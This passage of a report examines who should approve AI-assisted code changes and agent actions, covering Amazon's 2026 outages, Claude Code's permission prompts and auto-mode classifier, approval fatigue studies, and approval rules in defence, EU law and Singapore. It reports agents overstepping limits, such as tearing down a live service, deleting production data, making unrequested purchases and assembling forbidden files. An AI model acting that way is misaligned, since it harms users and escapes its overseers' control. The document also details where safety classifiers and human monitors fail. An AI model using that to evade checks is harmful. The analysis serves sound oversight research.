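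Comparing major changes, which boards review, with minor ones doesn't show whether boards help either. Major changes failed more than twice as often, but firms class them as major because they are risky. A fairer test would compare nearly identical changes on either side of the line between major and minor, as Berg did with mortgages on either side of a rating threshold. Neither DORA nor the FCA did this, so the objection could well explain why DORA found no effect on failures. The case against boards is therefore that they have a fairly clear drawback and an unproven benefit.

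### Amazon's outages in March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described internal documents about two of them. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On March 5, an outage kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders.

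The Financial Times then reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. The report, summarised in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, relied on an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, and a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" partly to AI-assisted changes. According to the Financial Times, the reference to AI was deleted from the briefing before the meeting to discuss it.

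Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting one engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

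It is still unclear whether Amazon ever planned the rule, so the episode can't serve as a test of senior approval. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents the extra senior reviews as something Amazon did and recommends them to other companies.

The rule would have been a poor fit for these outages. A senior engineer might have remembered from experience that the wiki was out of date, but one who checked the advice against the same page would have found that it matched. According to the internal documents, the far more costly outage on March 5 followed a change that somebody deployed without going through Amazon's formal documentation and approval process. Another approval requirement won't stop a change that skips approval unless the deployment system refuses to run it.

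### The 90-day reset

Amazon did tighten its controls for a time. Treadwell announced in the document temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business. NDTV describes a 90-day programme for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work, record the change in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that enforced Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell also promised more lasting safeguards, some based on fixed rules and some on AI agents.

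Amazon could introduce the programme and truthfully deny having a special approval rule for AI users. The programme covered changes according to the system they affected, whether or not an engineer had used AI, and the published descriptions include no requirement that reviewers be senior. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and the denial.

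The system a change affects is probably a better basis for its approval tier than whether AI was used. The system predicts how much damage a fault can do, and software can check which system is affected without asking the engineer. An engineer who took a chatbot's advice and then typed the change by hand might honestly call it unassisted, and the wiki incident seems to have been close to this.

Amazon proposed mandatory peer review after an earlier incident in which its coding agent, Kiro, tore down and replaced part of a live cloud service. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) objects that such review requires the very people Amazon had been laying off. The company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, though many were managers and it is unclear how many could have reviewed code.

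Amazon does not appear to have published any results from the 90 days. Even a sharp fall in outages would be hard to interpret, because Amazon introduced the second reviewer, the paperwork and the automated rules at the same time. Four serious incidents in a week is also unusual, so the following weeks would probably have been better even without any new rule. An October memo to engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), said engineers were best judged by long-term outcomes. It called counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures that still tracked useful output fairly well.

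### What happened to review when output doubled

Amazon's troubles raised the question of whether reviewers can keep up with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the pull requests merged per engineer within a year.

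The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Part of the increase might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

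The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, these percentages imply roughly the following numbers.

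| Review by a person | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but nine times as many changes had no human review at all. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those silent approvals may have come from careful readers who found nothing wrong. But reviewers had twice as many changes to read, and the changes were longer, so they probably read each one less carefully. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer has also argued that human approval fails when people have to do it repeatedly.

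Despite this, reversals made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Authors followed AI-authored changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features. Much human review may never have prevented the kind of fault that leads to a reversal. Alternatively, automated review may have caught as much as people had, or people may still have read the riskiest changes.

Reversals are also a crude measure. They miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain, and AI has made it easier to repair a faulty change than to reverse it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for pull requests in general, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or new. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI and paid for unlimited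 use of it, and a bank's payment system might not fare as well.

### The load on a small group of senior reviewers

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how much reviewing the rule reported at Amazon would require. The sample has 163 engineers below senior level and, in ascending rank, 110 senior, 55 staff and 16 principal engineers. If each of the 163 produces the average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 90% of them with AI, about 6,500 pull requests a month would need approval. The table assumes 21 working days a month and 15 minutes for each review.

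| Who must approve | Requests per approver per day | Time per day |
|---|---|---|
| The 110 senior engineers | 3 | 42 minutes |
| The 71 staff and principal engineers | 4 | 65 minutes |
| The 16 principal engineers | 19 | 4 hours 50 minutes |

The work looks manageable if all the senior engineers share it, though it would add to the reviews they already do for one another. If only the principal engineers could approve changes, they would spend more than half of each day on approvals. They would then have to either let requests queue, which would lead to the large releases DORA warns about, or approve changes they had barely read, like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded manager.

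The burden also grows with the success of the AI tools. At early 2025 output levels, the 16 principal engineers would have had about nine such requests a day. A company that bases its approval rule on last year's number of changes may leave its approvers with half the time they need.

Reserving senior approval for the most dangerous changes would make the load manageable. In the FCA's data, about 7% of changes were major. If the same share applied here, each principal engineer would receive one to two a day and could spend an hour on each with most of the day left over. That is still about 28 careful reviews a month, while the median reviewer in He's study commented on three. The company would have to treat reviewing as part of the job and reduce the engineers' other work.

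## AI coding agents: what people do with permission prompts

Someone using a coding agent may have to approve its steps as it works, as well as review the finished code in a pull request. The agent shows a command and the user allows or refuses it, which can happen hundreds of times in a session. Grigorev had switched off these permission prompts before he lost his database. Research published in 2026 suggests that people who leave them on get less protection than they might expect.

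### How an agent asks, and how a classifier can answer

The language model in a coding agent proposes commands, and the program around it runs them and can wait for the user's approval first. Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Many agents also let the user approve similar commands in advance. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 prompted users for approval during the work.

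Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that many actions skip the classifier. The agent can always read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project folder because a developer can review those edits later. The classifier checks all other actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding.

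An action therefore needs approval from only one of the two stages, like a project in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. As in that model, adding the second stage means that fewer harmless actions are blocked but more dangerous ones get through. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

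In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request without realising that it will overwrite the project's shared history. Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can supply information the user never gave. The user could say in seconds whether they approve of the action, but a senior approver elsewhere in the company would probably have to ask them.

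Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. A human approver who relies on the agent's summary lacks this protection. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

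In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor had recruited them for a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

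Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught a command, which is enough to fill in this table.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have stopped only six more dangerous commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 more. The dangerous commands that the classifier missed may have looked less alarming to people than the ones it blocked.

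Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. The drop may be due to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests. It may also be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful from the start. Given the 6% break-even rate in the original database example, asking the testers would have been worthwhile early in a session but not late in one.

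The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. The 0.4% wrongful block rate from March suggests that Anthropic's classifier is far from doing that, although the company has changed it since. Anthropic also sells the product and chose the comparison. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same name, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safe. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

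### Approved commands and rejected plans

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. The experiment is much better evidence of rubber-stamping, because every tester saw a command they should have refused.

The approval rate also leaves out commands that users never see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

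Users reject far more of the agent's plans, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. A plan covers the approach to a whole task, on which the user is likely to have an opinion, and it is easy to change before the work begins. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. In the developer survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 53% of respondents gave agents a lot of autonomy in testing, but only 34% did so in planning. xAI's *Plan mode* describes a coding agent that asks the user to review its plan even when commands are approved automatically.

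But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous steps, since a user may reject a safe plan because another design would be better. To compare plan review with command review, a researcher would have to plant dangerous steps in plans and count how many people noticed. Reviewing a plan would probably not have saved Grigorev's database either, because removing the leftovers with one command looked like a sensible plan.

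### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity Anthropic tested.

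These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged 1% of 100,000 manual sessions and 3% of 100,000 auto sessions, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. The ranking reverses whenever the system flags auto sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if, for example, it flags sessions in which the classifier blocked something dangerous the agent attempted.

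Users also choose their own mode, and may choose differently for different kinds of work. Some users have rules that let the agent run almost any program without asking. Claude Code follows these rules in manual mode but ignores them in auto mode, which gives auto mode another advantage besides the classifier. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that no one reviewed. That would be a good reason to remove such rules, but not evidence of how well people judge the commands they do see.

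### How many requests one person can review

If people pay less attention as requests pile up, sending them more could make an agent less safe. To explore this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) labelled 125 agent actions by hand as safe, needing approval or too dangerous to run. Fixed rules gave the clearer actions a risk score, and a language model scored the rest. A guard program then allowed actions with low scores and escalated the others to a reviewer.

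Turan first tested whether reviewers would agree about which actions were risky. The three "reviewers" were not people but a language model playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. This shows how much an attitude to risk can change the answer, but human colleagues might agree more or less than these three did.

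The reviewer's fatigue is simulated too. In Turan's model, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests that the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

More dangerous actions can get through if the guard escalates too few actions, or if it escalates so many that the reviewer tires and misses some. When C is 25, the reviewer's average detection rate is just under 50% if the guard escalates all 125 actions, and about 65% if it escalates only the riskiest 80. In the second case the guard allows a few dangerous actions itself, but fewer get through overall because the reviewer is more attentive. The table shows Turan's results for three values of C.

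| Requests before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this peak follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The exact percentages don't carry over to ordinary work, because two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous or at least needed approval. When nearly every action is harmless, escalating them all wastes far more attention, so the safest share to escalate is probably much lower. The model is also too optimistic about fresh reviewers, who catch everything at first, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% even early on. But in the model, if the total number of requests stays below C, the reviewer never tires and it is safest to escalate everything. The model therefore gives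 no reason to avoid sending a senior approver five requests a day.

One experiment found no benefit from a modest cut in permission prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who were asked to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Another group blocked 53.9% after a model approved eight harmless actions for them, leaving ten requests. The difference may well be due to chance, and 18 requests in about 11 minutes may be too few to cause much fatigue.

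A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve every action. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", but approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. People may relax after setting a protective rule, though Yan did not test that explanation. Some people may also have changed their minds when asked, as a traveller might decide to buy insurance when offered it for $12.

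### From approving each step to interrupting

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Another said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they decided to read nothing and shipped it once it passed a test.

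The survey respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. About 77% said they look more closely at riskier requests, such as those to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Many also supervise without approving each step, with about 69% saying they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works. The survey did not ask about seniority, so it can't show whether senior engineers read requests more carefully.

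Usage data shows a similar shift as people gain experience with the tool. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops working. Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise and now step in when something needs attention.

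This is plausible, but an agent that works without asking may also do more in each turn, giving the user more to interrupt. Many interruptions have little to do with danger. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works only if the user notices in time, which is unlikely with a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS.

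### Prompts that hide the danger

Sometimes the prompt does not give even an attentive reader enough information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, approval was automatic because the user had turned off the prompts. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough, and a few reports involved both problems. Of the cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% were at least partly irreversible.

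An experienced engineer might notice that a command to delete a file named "~" could erase the user's whole home folder, as it did in one report. But the reports also show that more attention is not always enough, because nobody can tell from the command "python3 setup.py" what setup.py contains. The reports cannot show how often prompts prevent harm, because people rarely report harm that was prevented.

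Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. The user can review one list of changes instead of guessing what each command will do. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid the damage itself. In the other three, the system held the changes for the user's review. But the system covers only files on the user's computer, so it could not have restored Grigorev's cloud database. It also cannot undo the leak of a password, so the agent still needs the user's permission to read sensitive files.

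A better permission prompt can also help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the problem is visible only in how the agent made the file. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the approval screen showed.

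| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

From the first screen to the last, the detection rate rose from 45% to about 76%, while the wrongful refusal rate rose from about 8% to 14%. Most of the gain in detection came from giving approvers more facts. Linking the relevant steps seemed to help further, but only 20 people saw each screen, so that improvement could be due to chance. The volunteers were not chosen for rank or experience, which suggests that ordinary approvers can do quite well with the right evidence.

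### A rare request to a senior approver

Anthropic's 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well a senior approver would do. The company hired the participants as testers, not as senior engineers. They worked on code that was not their own, faced no consequences if it broke, and saw the dangerous command in a stream of routine ones. A chief engineer who gets one request a week to change a production database, with time to read it and responsibility for the outcome, has a very different task. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which is compatible with its experiment because the experiment tested prompts in bulk.

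Such requests could be rare enough to avoid fatigue. In Anthropic's analysis of agents that use its models through its programming interface, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, although a language model made that judgement. If a senior approver reviewed only those, 1,000 actions would produce about eight requests. Most would still be harmless. If one in 100 were harmful and the approver saw five a month, the first harmful one would arrive after 20 months on average. By then the approver wouldn't be tired, but might have stopped expecting harmful requests. Hossain's volunteers had no chance to do that, because half of their requests were unsafe.

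Seniority may also matter less than knowledge of the system involved. In a study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic rated users' expertise at the particular task, so a senior engineer working in a new programming language counted as a novice. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above, so most of the gain came from basic competence and little from mastery. The study measured whether people got their work done, not whether they spotted dangerous actions, but it suggests that a competent engineer on the database team could be a better approver of database changes than a more senior engineer from another team.

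An organisation could run its own version of the August experiment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving approvers materially wrong proposals and blocking those proposals before they take effect. Senior approvers see few requests, which protects them from fatigue but also makes them hard to test. An approver who receives five requests a month would see 60 a year, including six tests if one in ten were planted. At that rate, collecting the 40 planted faults that separated weaker from stronger candidates fairly reliably in the earlier example would take almost seven years, so the approver would need separate practice cases as well.

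## Existing rules on who must approve what an AI system does

Governments and AI companies have published rules that an organisation can use as a starting point for approving what its own AI agents do. Some require approval of a whole system before anyone uses it, while others require approval of single actions, as a permission prompt does. The table compares a US Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, the European Union's AI Act, Singapore's voluntary guidance on agents, two commercial products, and two AI laboratories' access rules for their own staff.

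| Rule | What needs approval | Who approves | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | An autonomous weapon, before development and again before use | Three senior officials each time | The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Acting on a match from remote biometric identification | Two competent, trained people with authority | No exception for urgency |
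| Singapore's framework | An agent's high-stakes or irreversible actions | People the organisation chooses | Left to the organisation |
| ChatGPT agent | Purchases and similar actions | The user | The user can stop the agent or take over |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Actions the developer selects | The application's user | Left to the developer |
| Anthropic and OpenAI access rules | An employee's access to sensitive systems | One or more other people | No public procedure |

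Only the directive reserves approval for people of high rank.

### Autonomous weapons: six approvals from four officials

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must all approve such a weapon before formal development begins. Before it goes into use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve it.

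These officials approve the weapon rather than each strike, so a commander can use it many times without asking them again. The commander must still follow the laws of war, and operators need training in what the weapon can and can't do. Senior officials can spend weeks on a single approval because it may cover thousands of uses, but they have to decide without knowing who will be near the target on a particular day.

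The officials have seven points to verify at each stage. Before development, they check whether the design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and whether the weapon will stop or seek its operator's input if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area. Before use, they need evidence rather than plans, such as results from realistic tests, a completed legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports them. Their list is much more specific than the one the FBI director had when certifying the purpose of a wiretap.

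However, one of the seven points is the vague requirement that the weapon allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper for the view that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. Two conscientious officials could therefore disagree about whether the same design meets the requirement.

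### Weapons that avoid the senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, don't need the senior review. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, such as those that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. Department guidance must require a written record of why a weapon is exempt. The working group can advise on doubtful cases only when asked, so the outcome depends on the people classifying the weapon, as it did with self-defence strikes.

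Whether a weapon qualifies for the semi-autonomous exemption depends on how its developer intends people to use it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons in service could act autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. Commanders may not use such a weapon autonomously without the required approval. This restriction is weaker than a technical barrier, just as telling a coding agent to leave the production database alone is weaker than blocking its access.

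The exemption may also cover software that determines which targets people see. Under the 2023 text, software can find and rank targets without making a weapon autonomous if an operator still selects them. A system like Maven would therefore probably avoid the senior review as long as a person makes the final selection, however quickly. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for extending the definition to any software that can itself select and engage targets, including software that directs many drones at once. That would cover more software, but not software that leaves the final selection to a hurried operator.

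### Waivers and the 2026 revision

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't remove the directive's separate requirements for testing and human judgement. A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of every waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some hospitals handle urgency by letting a junior doctor give the first dose of an antibiotic without approval. The Pentagon instead replaces several senior approvers with one who ranks above them. This is workable because the decision concerns a weapon, not a patient who needs treatment within the hour.

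The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of June 5, 2026, and a review every year. The memorandum is meant to speed up military use of AI while respecting the chain of command, but doesn't specify whether to keep the senior review. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defense secretary that a rapid update would be risky if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

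The update was still pending when Just Security wrote about it in July. Its deadline passed on September 3, and a newer version could change any of the approval rules in the 2023 text. Congress may also change the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate draft with its own rules for autonomous weapons and a less detailed House version that would require the Pentagon to update the directive. It was uncertain whether the Senate draft would become law.

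There is no published count of the weapons the officials have approved or refused. In early 2023, ten years after the directive was first issued, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had yet needed the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for those that did. Later that year, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

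A review requirement could influence weapon design even if no weapon ever goes through review, because developers might design weapons to qualify for the exemptions. This would improve safety if the operator kept a real choice, but not if developers only relabeled the weapon. Congress now requires an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but even a complete list of approved weapons would leave out those that developers redesigned to avoid review or never proposed.

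### Two people to confirm a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires human supervision of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, rather than prior approval of what they do. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority is the closest to a seniority requirement, but a junior employee can have it if the organisation lets them overrule the system.

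The requirement is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching camera footage of passers-by against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The second check prevents wrongful stops only if the second person doesn't simply accept the first one's answer, as with Sah and Stiglitz's two evaluators. The word "separately" is therefore essential, but the Act does little to guarantee independence. Its recitals allow the system's operator to be one of the two checkers and suggest that an automatic log of both checks could be enough. Such a log can record that two people clicked, and perhaps how long each took, but not whether the second judged independently. Both people also start from the same suggested match, so automation bias could lead them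 to make the same mistake.

Article 14 has no exception for urgent cases. However, EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception could remove the check where it is most valuable.

A separate article of the Act covers live facial recognition by police in public places. In countries that permit it, a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop and delete the data and results, but this doesn't reverse any arrests already made.

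Article 14 does not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, shortly before the original date for most high-risk systems. The law moved the date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. So there are no results yet on how often the second person disagrees or whether the requirement prevents wrongful stops.

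### Singapore's checkpoints for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It covers single actions. Under it, organisations should define checkpoints where an agent needs a person's approval, such as before it edits sensitive data, makes a payment or permanently deletes something. Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's assigned work, can also trigger a checkpoint. Users can add their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases.

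Grigorev's last command would have reached a checkpoint because it was irreversible. The trigger for unusual behaviour might have helped more, because an approver who learned that an agent assigned to a new website was about to change the live one would have had a specific reason to refuse.

The framework has no general requirement for a senior approver. It recommends training the people who approve actions to recognise common failures, and auditing whether their oversight still works. It also recommends approval requests that are easy to read instead of long logs. Shorter requests could reduce fatigue, but they can leave out a fact the approver needs, as the short descriptions in Hossain's experiment did.

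No study has yet measured whether organisations that follow the framework have fewer harmful AI actions, or how often their approvers refuse a request. Singapore also organised the scientific meeting in May 2026 that led to a report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). They list human oversight among ten principles for managing agents, along with least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs. They acknowledge that the evidence is much more mature for some principles than for others.

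### Confirmation in commercial agents

At launch in July 2025, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent to ask for the user's confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, such as making a purchase. Some tasks, such as sending email, required the user to watch while the agent worked. OpenAI had also trained the agent to refuse certain high-risk tasks, including bank transfers, so no user could approve them, whatever their rank or experience.

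The user usually knows the purpose of the task better than anyone else, but doesn't need any particular training. In OpenAI's published tests of Operator, an earlier agent, it asked for confirmation when it should have 92% of the time on average, across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. This figure doesn't show how often problems are caught, because the user still has to notice them.

If an agent asked for approval before 92% of dangerous actions and users refused 13.6% of those requests, as Anthropic's testers did, users would refuse only about 12.5% of all dangerous actions. Training the agent to ask every time would add about one percentage point. If the agent still asked 92% of the time but users refused half of the dangerous requests, the share refused would rise to 46%. Better judgement by users, or an automated check like Claude Code's classifier, could therefore help much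 more than training the agent to ask more often.

Developers at companies that build their own agents with Amazon Bedrock Agents can require the user's confirmation before an agent calls a particular function. For example, if an employee asks an agent to book a week's holiday, the employee answers yes or no before the agent submits the request. With a second option, called return of control, the agent passes the prepared request to the company's own software, which can let the employee correct the dates before submitting it.

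Amazon recommends confirmation partly as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or document. Confirmation works only if the user can see from the request that something is wrong. An employee would probably notice a holiday booked for the wrong month, but might miss one changed digit in a supplier's bank account number. Neither Amazon nor OpenAI has published how often users refuse these requests, or how many of the refused actions would have caused harm.

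### Two-person rules inside AI laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described rules that require more than one person for sensitive access. In 2023, Anthropic advocated that no employee have permanent access to critical production systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a co-worker, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. In May 2025, the company listed two-party authorisation among its protections for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to sensitive resources, including weights, needed approval from multiple people.

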